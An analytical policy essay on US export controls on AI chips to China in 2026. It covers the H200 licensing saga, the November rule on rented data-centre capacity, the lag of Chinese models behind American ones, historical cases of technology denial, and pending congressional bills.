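In 2026 the United States offered China many more chips, and the Chinese government kept most of them out. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States, a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the country, and a cap on exports to China at half the number shipped to American customers.

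The United States approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, among them Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to about 100,000 of the chips (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). If all ten had the same allowance, they could have bought about a million. That would have made the H200 China's largest new source of computing power in 2026, ahead of the 880,000 H100-equivalents expected from Huawei.

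By mid-May Nvidia had not sold any. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) gives two main reasons for the refusal. First, Chinese officials wanted to keep the market for Chinese chips, even if the country's AI models were worse for a few years. They had done the same with payment cards, keeping Visa and Mastercard out while the Chinese network UnionPay improved. Second, they expected the United States to reverse its policy again. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a very capable model that worked well with the H20. The United States banned the H20 that April and allowed it again in July, after which Chinese officials told companies not to buy it.

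China could refuse partly because it had an alternative. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's largest source of computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The Chinese government eased its restrictions on H200 imports slightly during the summer. In July the technology publication The Information reported that officials would let companies import some H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000, but wanted them to use Chinese chips for running finished models. That month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, though most of the chips they were allowed had to stay outside the mainland.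 By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

Another 600,000 or so chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high. If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

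On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecasts (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Nvidia gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had argued hardest for the sales, had resigned five days earlier. Trump met Xi Jinping on 19 November and suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

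Chinese companies wanted more foreign chips than their government let in. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. So some of the shortage in 2026 came from Chinese policy rather than the American controls.

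### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the practice on 16 November 2026, a Chinese company could rent banned chips in Malaysia or Singapore, usually without breaking any American rule. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the restriction's aim as limiting China's use of American chips to train its best models.

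The rule took effect on 19 November, and National Law Review (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Anyone supplying advanced AI chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if the centre gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is BIS's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores almost 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.
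- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence wherever they end up, unless the buyer is American and its purchases are reported monthly.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar licence requirement, with an exception for approved organisations. A Chinese customer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its work among connected sites, because BIS counts them together. But the rule exempts computers used only to recommend products or videos, which should help companies like ByteDance and Alibaba.

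The threshold is less than a thousandth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power China rents. It covers almost any AI data centre, according to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). But a large gap remains, because Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*.

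Brookings argued in June that China's reported use of foreign chips was too small to show real dependence. But after the rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when Tencent could train its next models (CNA, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Alibaba warned that its plans for data centres abroad might suffer. Lenders have delayed or are re-examining four loans worth $7.8 billion for Asian data centres that serve Chinese companies (Faisal 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*).

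If China's total computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the world's, losing the 24% that the Institute for Progress attributes to rented chips would set China back by about three and a half months. Losing the 36% that ChinaTalk attributes to them would set it back by almost six months. The setback will be smaller if BIS grants many licences or Chinese companies move to data centres in the United States, and larger if China's own computing power grows more slowly.

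### Months behind in models, years behind in chips

The best Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones than one would expect from these chip totals. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind. He put Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind, although Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford.

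Most other estimates are longer:

- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models. It reports that recent restrictions could stretch the lag to nine.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that lag for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on tests of hacking skill.
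- *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones.

The private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can train a model on public questions, even by accident. Kimi's real lag may therefore be longer than 93 days. But none of these estimates covers Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out in mid-November and is not open-weight, so the best Chinese model could be closer to the frontier than Kimi is.

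The gap between models is even less stable when measured in points than in months. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, published in October, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between open and closed models on one well-known index from 12 points to three. By late November the same index showed Kimi 18 points behind. By then Anthropic had released a stronger model, and the company that runs the index had changed its tests.

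Chinese models lag by three to ten months, while China is roughly two years behind the United States in computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a country needs about two years to grow sevenfold. Counting rented chips as Chinese reduces the ratio to about five and the gap to a year and nine months.

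The controls did not cause the whole lag in models either, since American companies started with more money and staff. Zilan Qian of the research group GovAI reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's workforce at the end of 2025, and that leading Chinese laboratories paid about an eighth of American salaries. The chip shortage may have caused some of these differences, because she also thinks it makes Chinese companies less attractive to researchers.

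### Why the models are closer than the chips

Efficient methods explain some of the difference. Moonshot changed how the layers of its models pass information to one another, and in its experiments the new design matched the old one with 20% less computing power in training (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*). At a 2.5-fold annual rate, that saving equals about three months' growth. Several such improvements could make up for a large part of the shortage. But Moonshot published this one, and it no longer narrows the gap if American companies use it too.

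Chinese developers may also learn from American models by training their own models on the American models' answers, which is called distillation. American companies say this is common, while several Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. Anthropic and others strengthened their defences against it in autumn 2026. She Zongming points out that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro improved anyway, and takes this as evidence that Chinese progress does not depend on copying. This evidence is weak, because Moonshot could have collected training material before the new defences were in place. A model that Moonshot starts training in 2027 would be a better test.

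Chinese companies rented newer chips than they could legally import. K3.1 Pro came out in October, before BIS restricted those rentals, so its short lag doesn't show how well Chinese developers will perform without rented chips. Zhipu has reportedly already postponed some releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

Another explanation is that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, now takes less than half of developers' computing power. Qian cites an estimate that this stage took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 but would take 7% by late 2026. The share used for later training, in which the model practises particular tasks, would rise from about 5% to 55%. At that 7% share, a Chinese company with an eighth of an American rival's computing power could match the rival's first stage by using 56% of its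 own. Compared with the rival, it would then have very little left for later training, experiments and users.

This fits what Chinese developers complain about. Qian writes that a lack of computing power leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas. Comparing individual models would not reveal the effect of such a shortage until a company had missed several discoveries.

The effect on users is harder to measure. Epoch AI finds that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. But Brookings cites estimates that Chinese models cost about a sixth as much to use. At that price, a tenth of the revenue could pay for more than half as much text, so low revenue does not necessarily mean that the companies have few users. Castro (2026) says in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that much of China's computing power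 is unused, but he gives no figure. The high price of H200s suggests that good chips are scarce, and any idle chips are probably weaker or hard to use for AI.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient processors, but Qian considers advanced chips and memory the real limit.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's experience shows that a Chinese chip can be good enough to run a model but not to train one. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with encouragement from Chinese officials. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. The problems delayed the model's release by months.

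By June 2026 DeepSeek had released V4, which Brookings describes as close to the frontier and optimised to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. This is progress for Huawei, because running a popular model takes many chips, but it does not show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascends. Chinese officials also treated training and running models differently that summer, when they reserved the scarce H200s for training. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming tools to Huawei's, which should make its next attempt at training on Ascends easier.

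### What military AI needs

American officials also justify the controls by citing the danger that China's armed forces will use AI, but many military uses need few AI chips. A drone that recognises targets carries a small processor, not one made for data centres. An army that wants to summarise intelligence reports or plan supplies can download a finished Chinese model and run it on its own servers.

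Serving a model to staff requires a nearly fixed minimum number of chips, which can be roughly estimated. A server with eight H200s has enough memory to hold a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. A thousand of these servers could serve many thousands of staff and would need 8,000 chips. Even if it took three Ascends to replace each H200, that would be 24,000 Ascends, less than 2% of the 1.5 million that Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

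Other military work uses much more computing power. Examples are analysing video from thousands of cameras around the clock and running large numbers of AI agents that search for flaws in an enemy's software. For hacking, the quality of the model also matters, and a lag of six or seven months could decide who finds a flaw first. In this work the armed forces, like the companies, have to keep up with rivals whose AI keeps improving. But the Chinese government could give the armed forces first claim on the available chips, as the Soviet government did with computers.

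There is little evidence about which chips the Chinese military uses. Castro mentions a report on hundreds of cases in which military organisations tried to obtain Nvidia chips. Brookings, citing the analyst Paul Triolo, argues that these organisations can now do their work with Chinese chips. Both may be right, since a military laboratory may prefer Nvidia's chips for their familiar software without depending on them. The number of attempts is also a poor guide to how many chips they obtained.

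If a few thousand chips are enough, export controls can keep them out of China only by stopping almost every illegal shipment. If the United States had prevented 95% of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates, about 33,000 H100-equivalents would still have reached China, four times as many as the thousand servers need.

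## What the cases share, where they differ, and what each side takes from them for chip controls

The table compares nine programmes by what they were denied and how long they took to replace it.

| Programme | Item denied | Kind of goal | Stockpile | Substitution time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Uranium ore | Fixed threshold | About 300 tons captured in Germany | About 2 years, with East German ore | Bomb in 1949, earlier than almost every forecast |
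| Pakistani bomb | Centrifuge parts | Fixed threshold | None known, but China gave enriched uranium | About 8 years, with smuggled parts | Some delay, length unknown |
| Iranian enrichment | Special steel and carbon fibre | Fixed threshold for a bomb, continuous consumption for reactor fuel | Size unknown | Unknown | Older centrifuges up to 16 months late, newer ones probably later |
| Indian reactors | Natural uranium | Continuous consumption | An old surplus | Not complete after 34 years | Half capacity in 2007–08 |
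| Indian rocket engine | Engine technology | Fixed threshold | Seven Russian stages | 21 years | About 6 years of delay from denial |
| Soviet computers | Computers and chipmaking tools | Moving frontier | Little, but over 2,500 smuggled tools | Never | Mostly 3–10 years behind, partly because of the embargo |
| Russian missiles and drones | Chips and machine tools | Continuous consumption | About 2 extra months of chips, under a year of missiles | Not yet for chips | Output probably lower in 2022–23, then growing |
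| Huawei phones | Chips made in Taiwan | Moving frontier | About 2 years | 3 years | Device revenue halved |
| Chinese AI chips | AI chips, memory and chipmaking tools | Moving frontier | Nearly 3 million dies and 13 million memory stacks | Not yet | Huawei's 2026 output under 4% of Nvidia's |

### What goes with a large effect

Denial did the most lasting damage where the need kept growing. The Soviet Union could reach its fixed uranium target with poor ore and more labour. But by the time Soviet computer makers and Huawei replaced a product they had been denied, foreign rivals had usually moved on to a better one.

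The effect was also larger where the programme had no good substitute. India's reactors ran at half power because they had no other fuel to switch to, while Russian drone makers replaced an Iranian engine with a Chinese copy. Huawei is in between, because it can put ordinary memory in half its AI chips, but this makes them slower.

Controls on chipmaking tools slow domestic production itself. When the United States blocked sales of Intel's accelerators to Chinese supercomputer builders in 2015, it had not yet restricted most of these tools, and a Chinese chip replaced the accelerators a year or two late. Since 2022 Chinese AI chip makers have also had to work without the best tools. The Soviet case supports this, since the Pentagon thought smuggled tools had roughly halved the Soviet lag in microelectronics.

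How well denial works also depends on how many suppliers there are and whether they cooperate. Three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. India ran short of uranium because the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group mostly kept to their rule. Russia and Pakistan could both turn to China, which did not join the controls against them.

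The effect of bad management is harder to judge, because a badly run programme takes longer to replace an import but would also have made less use of it. Libya, for example, left much of its imported centrifuge plant in crates. Denial probably most delays a programme that is good enough to use an import but cannot quickly copy it. Chinese chipmaking fits that description much better than Libya's centrifuge programme did.

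Two cases fit this pattern poorly. India's rocket engine was a fixed goal, and the Russian stages gave Indian engineers plenty of time, yet they needed 21 years because they lacked experience, which nobody can stockpile. China's supercomputer builders faced a moving frontier, yet one of their machines led the world ranking 16 months after the United States announced its refusal. Scale probably explains this. Tianhe-2 used 48,000 accelerators, and a government that does not mind the cost can make that many, whereas Huawei has to make 1.5 million chips a year to reach even a few per cent of Nvidia's output.

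Nine cases are too few to tell which feature matters most. The case of Chinese AI chips combines four features: a growing need, no good substitute for the memory, controls on tools and a handful of suppliers. The AI controls are also only four years old, and for most of that time Chinese companies were drawing on stockpiles.

### Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

Two proposals for governing AI compare its chips with uranium. The first, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), likens training a model to enriching uranium. Miners and mills turn ore into uranium concentrate, which an enrichment plant turns into fuel or bomb material. Similarly, factories turn silicon into chips, which a data centre uses to produce a model. Enrichment and training are both long, expensive and possible to monitor.

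The second proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), goes further and calls on governments "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would confirm that obsolete ones had been destroyed. These controls are meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. To restrain China, the paper relies mainly on the threat that rival powers would sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Its uranium analogy is therefore not an argument for the present controls on China, although people sometimes use it that way.

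The comparison works best for supply. Unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers.

The 97% of uranium output that General Groves's allies controlled in 1945 also looked reassuring, but the Soviet Union turned to poor ore. China's equivalent is printing chips in several passes on older machines. Purified uranium is equally good whether it comes from rich or poor ore, but a chip made on older machines is worse. Holding a large share of current supply therefore gives more control over chips than it did over uranium.

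The analogy between uranium and chips does not hold for quantity. A bomb needs a fixed amount of uranium, which does not become obsolete, while the number of chips needed to keep up with the leading AI developers keeps rising.

Sastry and colleagues point out, however, that a developer seeking one particular dangerous ability needs less computing power over time, as algorithms and hardware improve. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year. A group with a sixteenth of what the first developer used could then match that ability four years later without buying another chip. Chip controls would therefore do more to keep a rival state from catching up than to permanently keep a terrorist group from gaining an ability that already exists.

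A finished model is also much easier to pass on than a bomb. Sastry and colleagues observe that a weapon design is not much use without the nuclear material, but that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can use the model without having to train it. Several of the best Chinese models are free to download. Chips are harder to detect at a border than uranium because they are not radioactive.

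Supporters of chip controls give nuclear export controls some credit for the small number of nuclear states. Kemp's survey of centrifuge programmes suggests that supply controls deserve only a modest share of that credit. Many countries that could have built a bomb did not want one, whereas almost every large country wants advanced AI.

### Does denial speed up home production?

Companies that lose a supplier usually look for another, so domestic production very likely rises. The harder questions are how much it rises and whether that makes up for the lost imports.

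The most careful evidence comes from a study of a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. A draft of the rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after public comments and a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used customs, company and patent records from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 removed categories.

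| Outcome after 2007 | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of the restricted goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of the restricted goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to the restricted goods | +361% |

These firms did not find enough foreign suppliers to replace the American ones, and they did much more research. Private firms account for most of the increase. The 361% is a rise from a low base, from roughly one related application a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. The increase in research spending is less certain than it appears in the table, because it is no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues match each affected firm with a very similar one. The restricted goods were also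 the more military ones, so the Chinese government might have supported work on them anyway.

Studies of the Entity List give a more mixed picture. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, World Bank, 2024) uses patent records to compare 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted firms. The listed firms applied for fewer patents, and their patents were cited less often. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. But patenting rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to the listed firms' fields, which fits the finding about suppliers after 2007.

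Listing also makes firms smaller. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026), Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compared 149 listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2012 to 2024. Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower. They found no significant effect on solvency, but they could study only firms that were still reporting at least three years after listing. Some firms may also have moved business to new companies that the data miss, in which case China as a whole lost less than the listed firms did. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies in which listed firms increased their research or patenting.

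These results can all be true, since a listed company may lose sales and American partners while spending more on research and giving new orders to Chinese suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, found that the targeted Chinese firms did form new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Non-American companies that already supplied those firms also earned more. Patents also show less cooperation between the two countries. According to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the affected fields compared with others, while Chinese applications at home did not fall significantly.

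None of these studies isolates the effect of the 2022 chip controls, which is hard to measure because China already had plans to develop its chip industry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the Chinese government issued a national policy for the industry in 2014, so some of the industry's growth since 2022 would have happened without the controls. The controls probably added to that growth mainly by giving Chinese manufacturers customers who had previously preferred foreign products.

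Patents are also a poor measure of what a factory can produce. China's memory manufacturers have had a strong incentive to make HBM since December 2024, but by November 2026 none could do so in volume.

The controls would backfire only if they added more to Chinese production than they cut from imports. Suppose half of Huawei's expected output in 2026 exists only because of the controls. That half would be about 440,000 H100-equivalents, which is 2% of Nvidia's output measured by computing power. Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought more than 2% of Nvidia's output if both governments had let them. Without controls, Huawei could also have kept ordering chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so the controls may have raised SMIC's output while lowering Huawei's.

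The balance could change if the extra research compounds over many years, but so far Huawei is growing too slowly for that. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman, warns that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Shipments therefore grew at most 1.9-fold in a year when the world's AI computing capacity grew about 2.5-fold. Huawei's newest chips are also slower than the ones they replace.

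### Four policies

People who accept most of this evidence still disagree about what governments should do.

#### Deny both chips and tools

A ban on chips alone would reserve the Chinese market for Chinese manufacturers, who could still buy the machines to supply it. Banning the machines too keeps those manufacturers from filling the gap. The need for AI chips grows so fast that a few years of slow production leave a country far behind. The ban on foreign memory has already held back Huawei's output. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe the broader American advantage as an "underground empire", built on control of key points in technology and finance. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares the CoCom embargo with the present controls, asks whether this power is as great as its supporters claim.

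The main objection is that many of the key suppliers are Dutch, Japanese or South Korean. They lose sales under a policy set in Washington, and their governments may stop cooperating. A complete ban also gives China the strongest reason to develop its own tools. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that further restrictions would speed up that work.

Export controls also hurt American companies. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that US suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, an average of $857 million each, when the government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. The suppliers did not replace those customers within three years. However, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation.

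#### Sell chips but deny tools

The aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software, so that Chinese manufacturers have fewer customers and less money for research. Evidence from the 2007 rule gives this some support, since firms and their suppliers did more research after they lost their imports, and continued sales might have prevented some of that research.

European politicians see a double standard. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, complained that Washington wants to block sales of European machines while American companies sell chips to China, according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Blocking machines while selling chips is logical if the goal is to keep China dependent on American chips, but the Netherlands would lose sales while American companies kept theirs.

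A more basic problem is that the buyer has to agree to become dependent. In 2026 the Chinese government kept out most of the H200s that the United States was willing to sell, and planned to admit a limited number for training. This would give China foreign chips where it needs them most and still protect its own manufacturers. China could also use the computing power immediately, while any dependence would take years to develop and would end if either government changed its policy.

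#### Drop most controls

Opponents of chip controls argue that technology spreads anyway and that a country stays ahead by innovating. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little historical evidence that a performance gap caused by export controls lasts long. Townhall gives the example of commercial satellites, which Congress put under the same export rules as missiles in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts.

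*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimates that US companies would lose about $77 billion in chip industry sales in the first year after a complete break with China. Long concludes that the government should keep controls to a minimum. But in the same model, companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. Most of the US loss therefore comes from allies continuing to sell to China, which is as good an argument for persuading those allies to join the controls as for dropping the controls.

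The satellite case has the same limitation, because capable foreign manufacturers were free to sell. Some gaps do last, as with the Soviet Union, which remained years behind in computers for as long as it existed, although the embargo was only one of the reasons. The main objection to dropping controls is that Chinese developers would immediately get much more computing power, while the benefits to American innovation are uncertain and would come later.

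#### Treat denial as bought time

The fourth policy is to accept that China will eventually make what it needs. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may only delay the spread of an AI capability, so society has to use the time to prepare. Developers could use a lead to test their models more thoroughly before release. Governments could use it to strengthen defences against hacking and biological weapons, or to negotiate.

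Belfield proposes an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would accept inspection in return for access to the best chips, which they could import only if an international agency had certified that they regulate advanced AI properly. The 2015 Iran agreement offered a similar exchange and cut the number of working centrifuges far more than import controls had.

India is a less encouraging precedent because it put up with its uranium shortage rather than open all its reactors to inspection. A government that values its independence may prefer slow domestic production to foreign inspection, and China is much better able to supply itself than India was.

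A few countries may also lose control of the chip supply before inspectors have the equipment they need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical methods for checking how people use AI chips. Coarser methods, such as measuring a data centre's power consumption, already work. A tamper-proof meter inside the chip would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread. If work started now, such meters would be common between about 2032 and 2034, when China may have its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. An agreement that depends on a few countries controlling the supply may therefore have to begin with simpler checks.

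The controls do not ensure that anyone uses the time well. If American developers use their whole lead to build more powerful models, the controls will have changed who is ahead without making the technology safer.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress is close to passing three bills that would mostly strengthen the first policy: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to vote on the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The White House has advised on parts of the three bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for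 tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. At the current rate, the world's AI computing capacity would roughly quadruple in that time. The H200, which the administration already licenses, is a generation older. The bill also targets Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which the Commerce Department began to restrict in November.

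The Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smuggling, would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one method, in which a chip measures how long signals take to reach it from known places. The method is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Nvidia software that can locate chips for government audits.

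The MATCH Act would give American officials 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90 days, to persuade allies to match American controls on chipmaking tools (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the talks failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American restrictions on the foreign companies' machines. The bill covers immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the type SMIC uses for its advanced chips, as well as the more advanced machines that China already cannot buy.

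Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government's "focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed." His ministry says each country should decide its own export controls, and Germany has also objected to the act. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank quoted by Freedom Bunker, says Europe's main security problem is Russia and many Europeans doubt American support against it. Asking Europeans for a sacrifice over China is therefore harder than it was during the Cold War, when the allies faced the same main adversary.

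The negotiating period could weaken the bill, because Chinese companies could use it to buy the machines they expect to lose, as they did with foreign memory in December 2024. If the president signs the bill by the end of December, the first deadline will fall in May 2027 and the extended one in August. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, down from 29% in 2025, so a rush of orders would show up in its accounts.

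Machines bought in such a rush would still need spare parts and repairs. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China. Eastland reports that the current version lets them do so with American permission. Stockpiled machines will gradually become less reliable if officials rarely grant that permission. But if they usually grant it, a Chinese factory that buys enough machines by next summer could keep making advanced chips for years.
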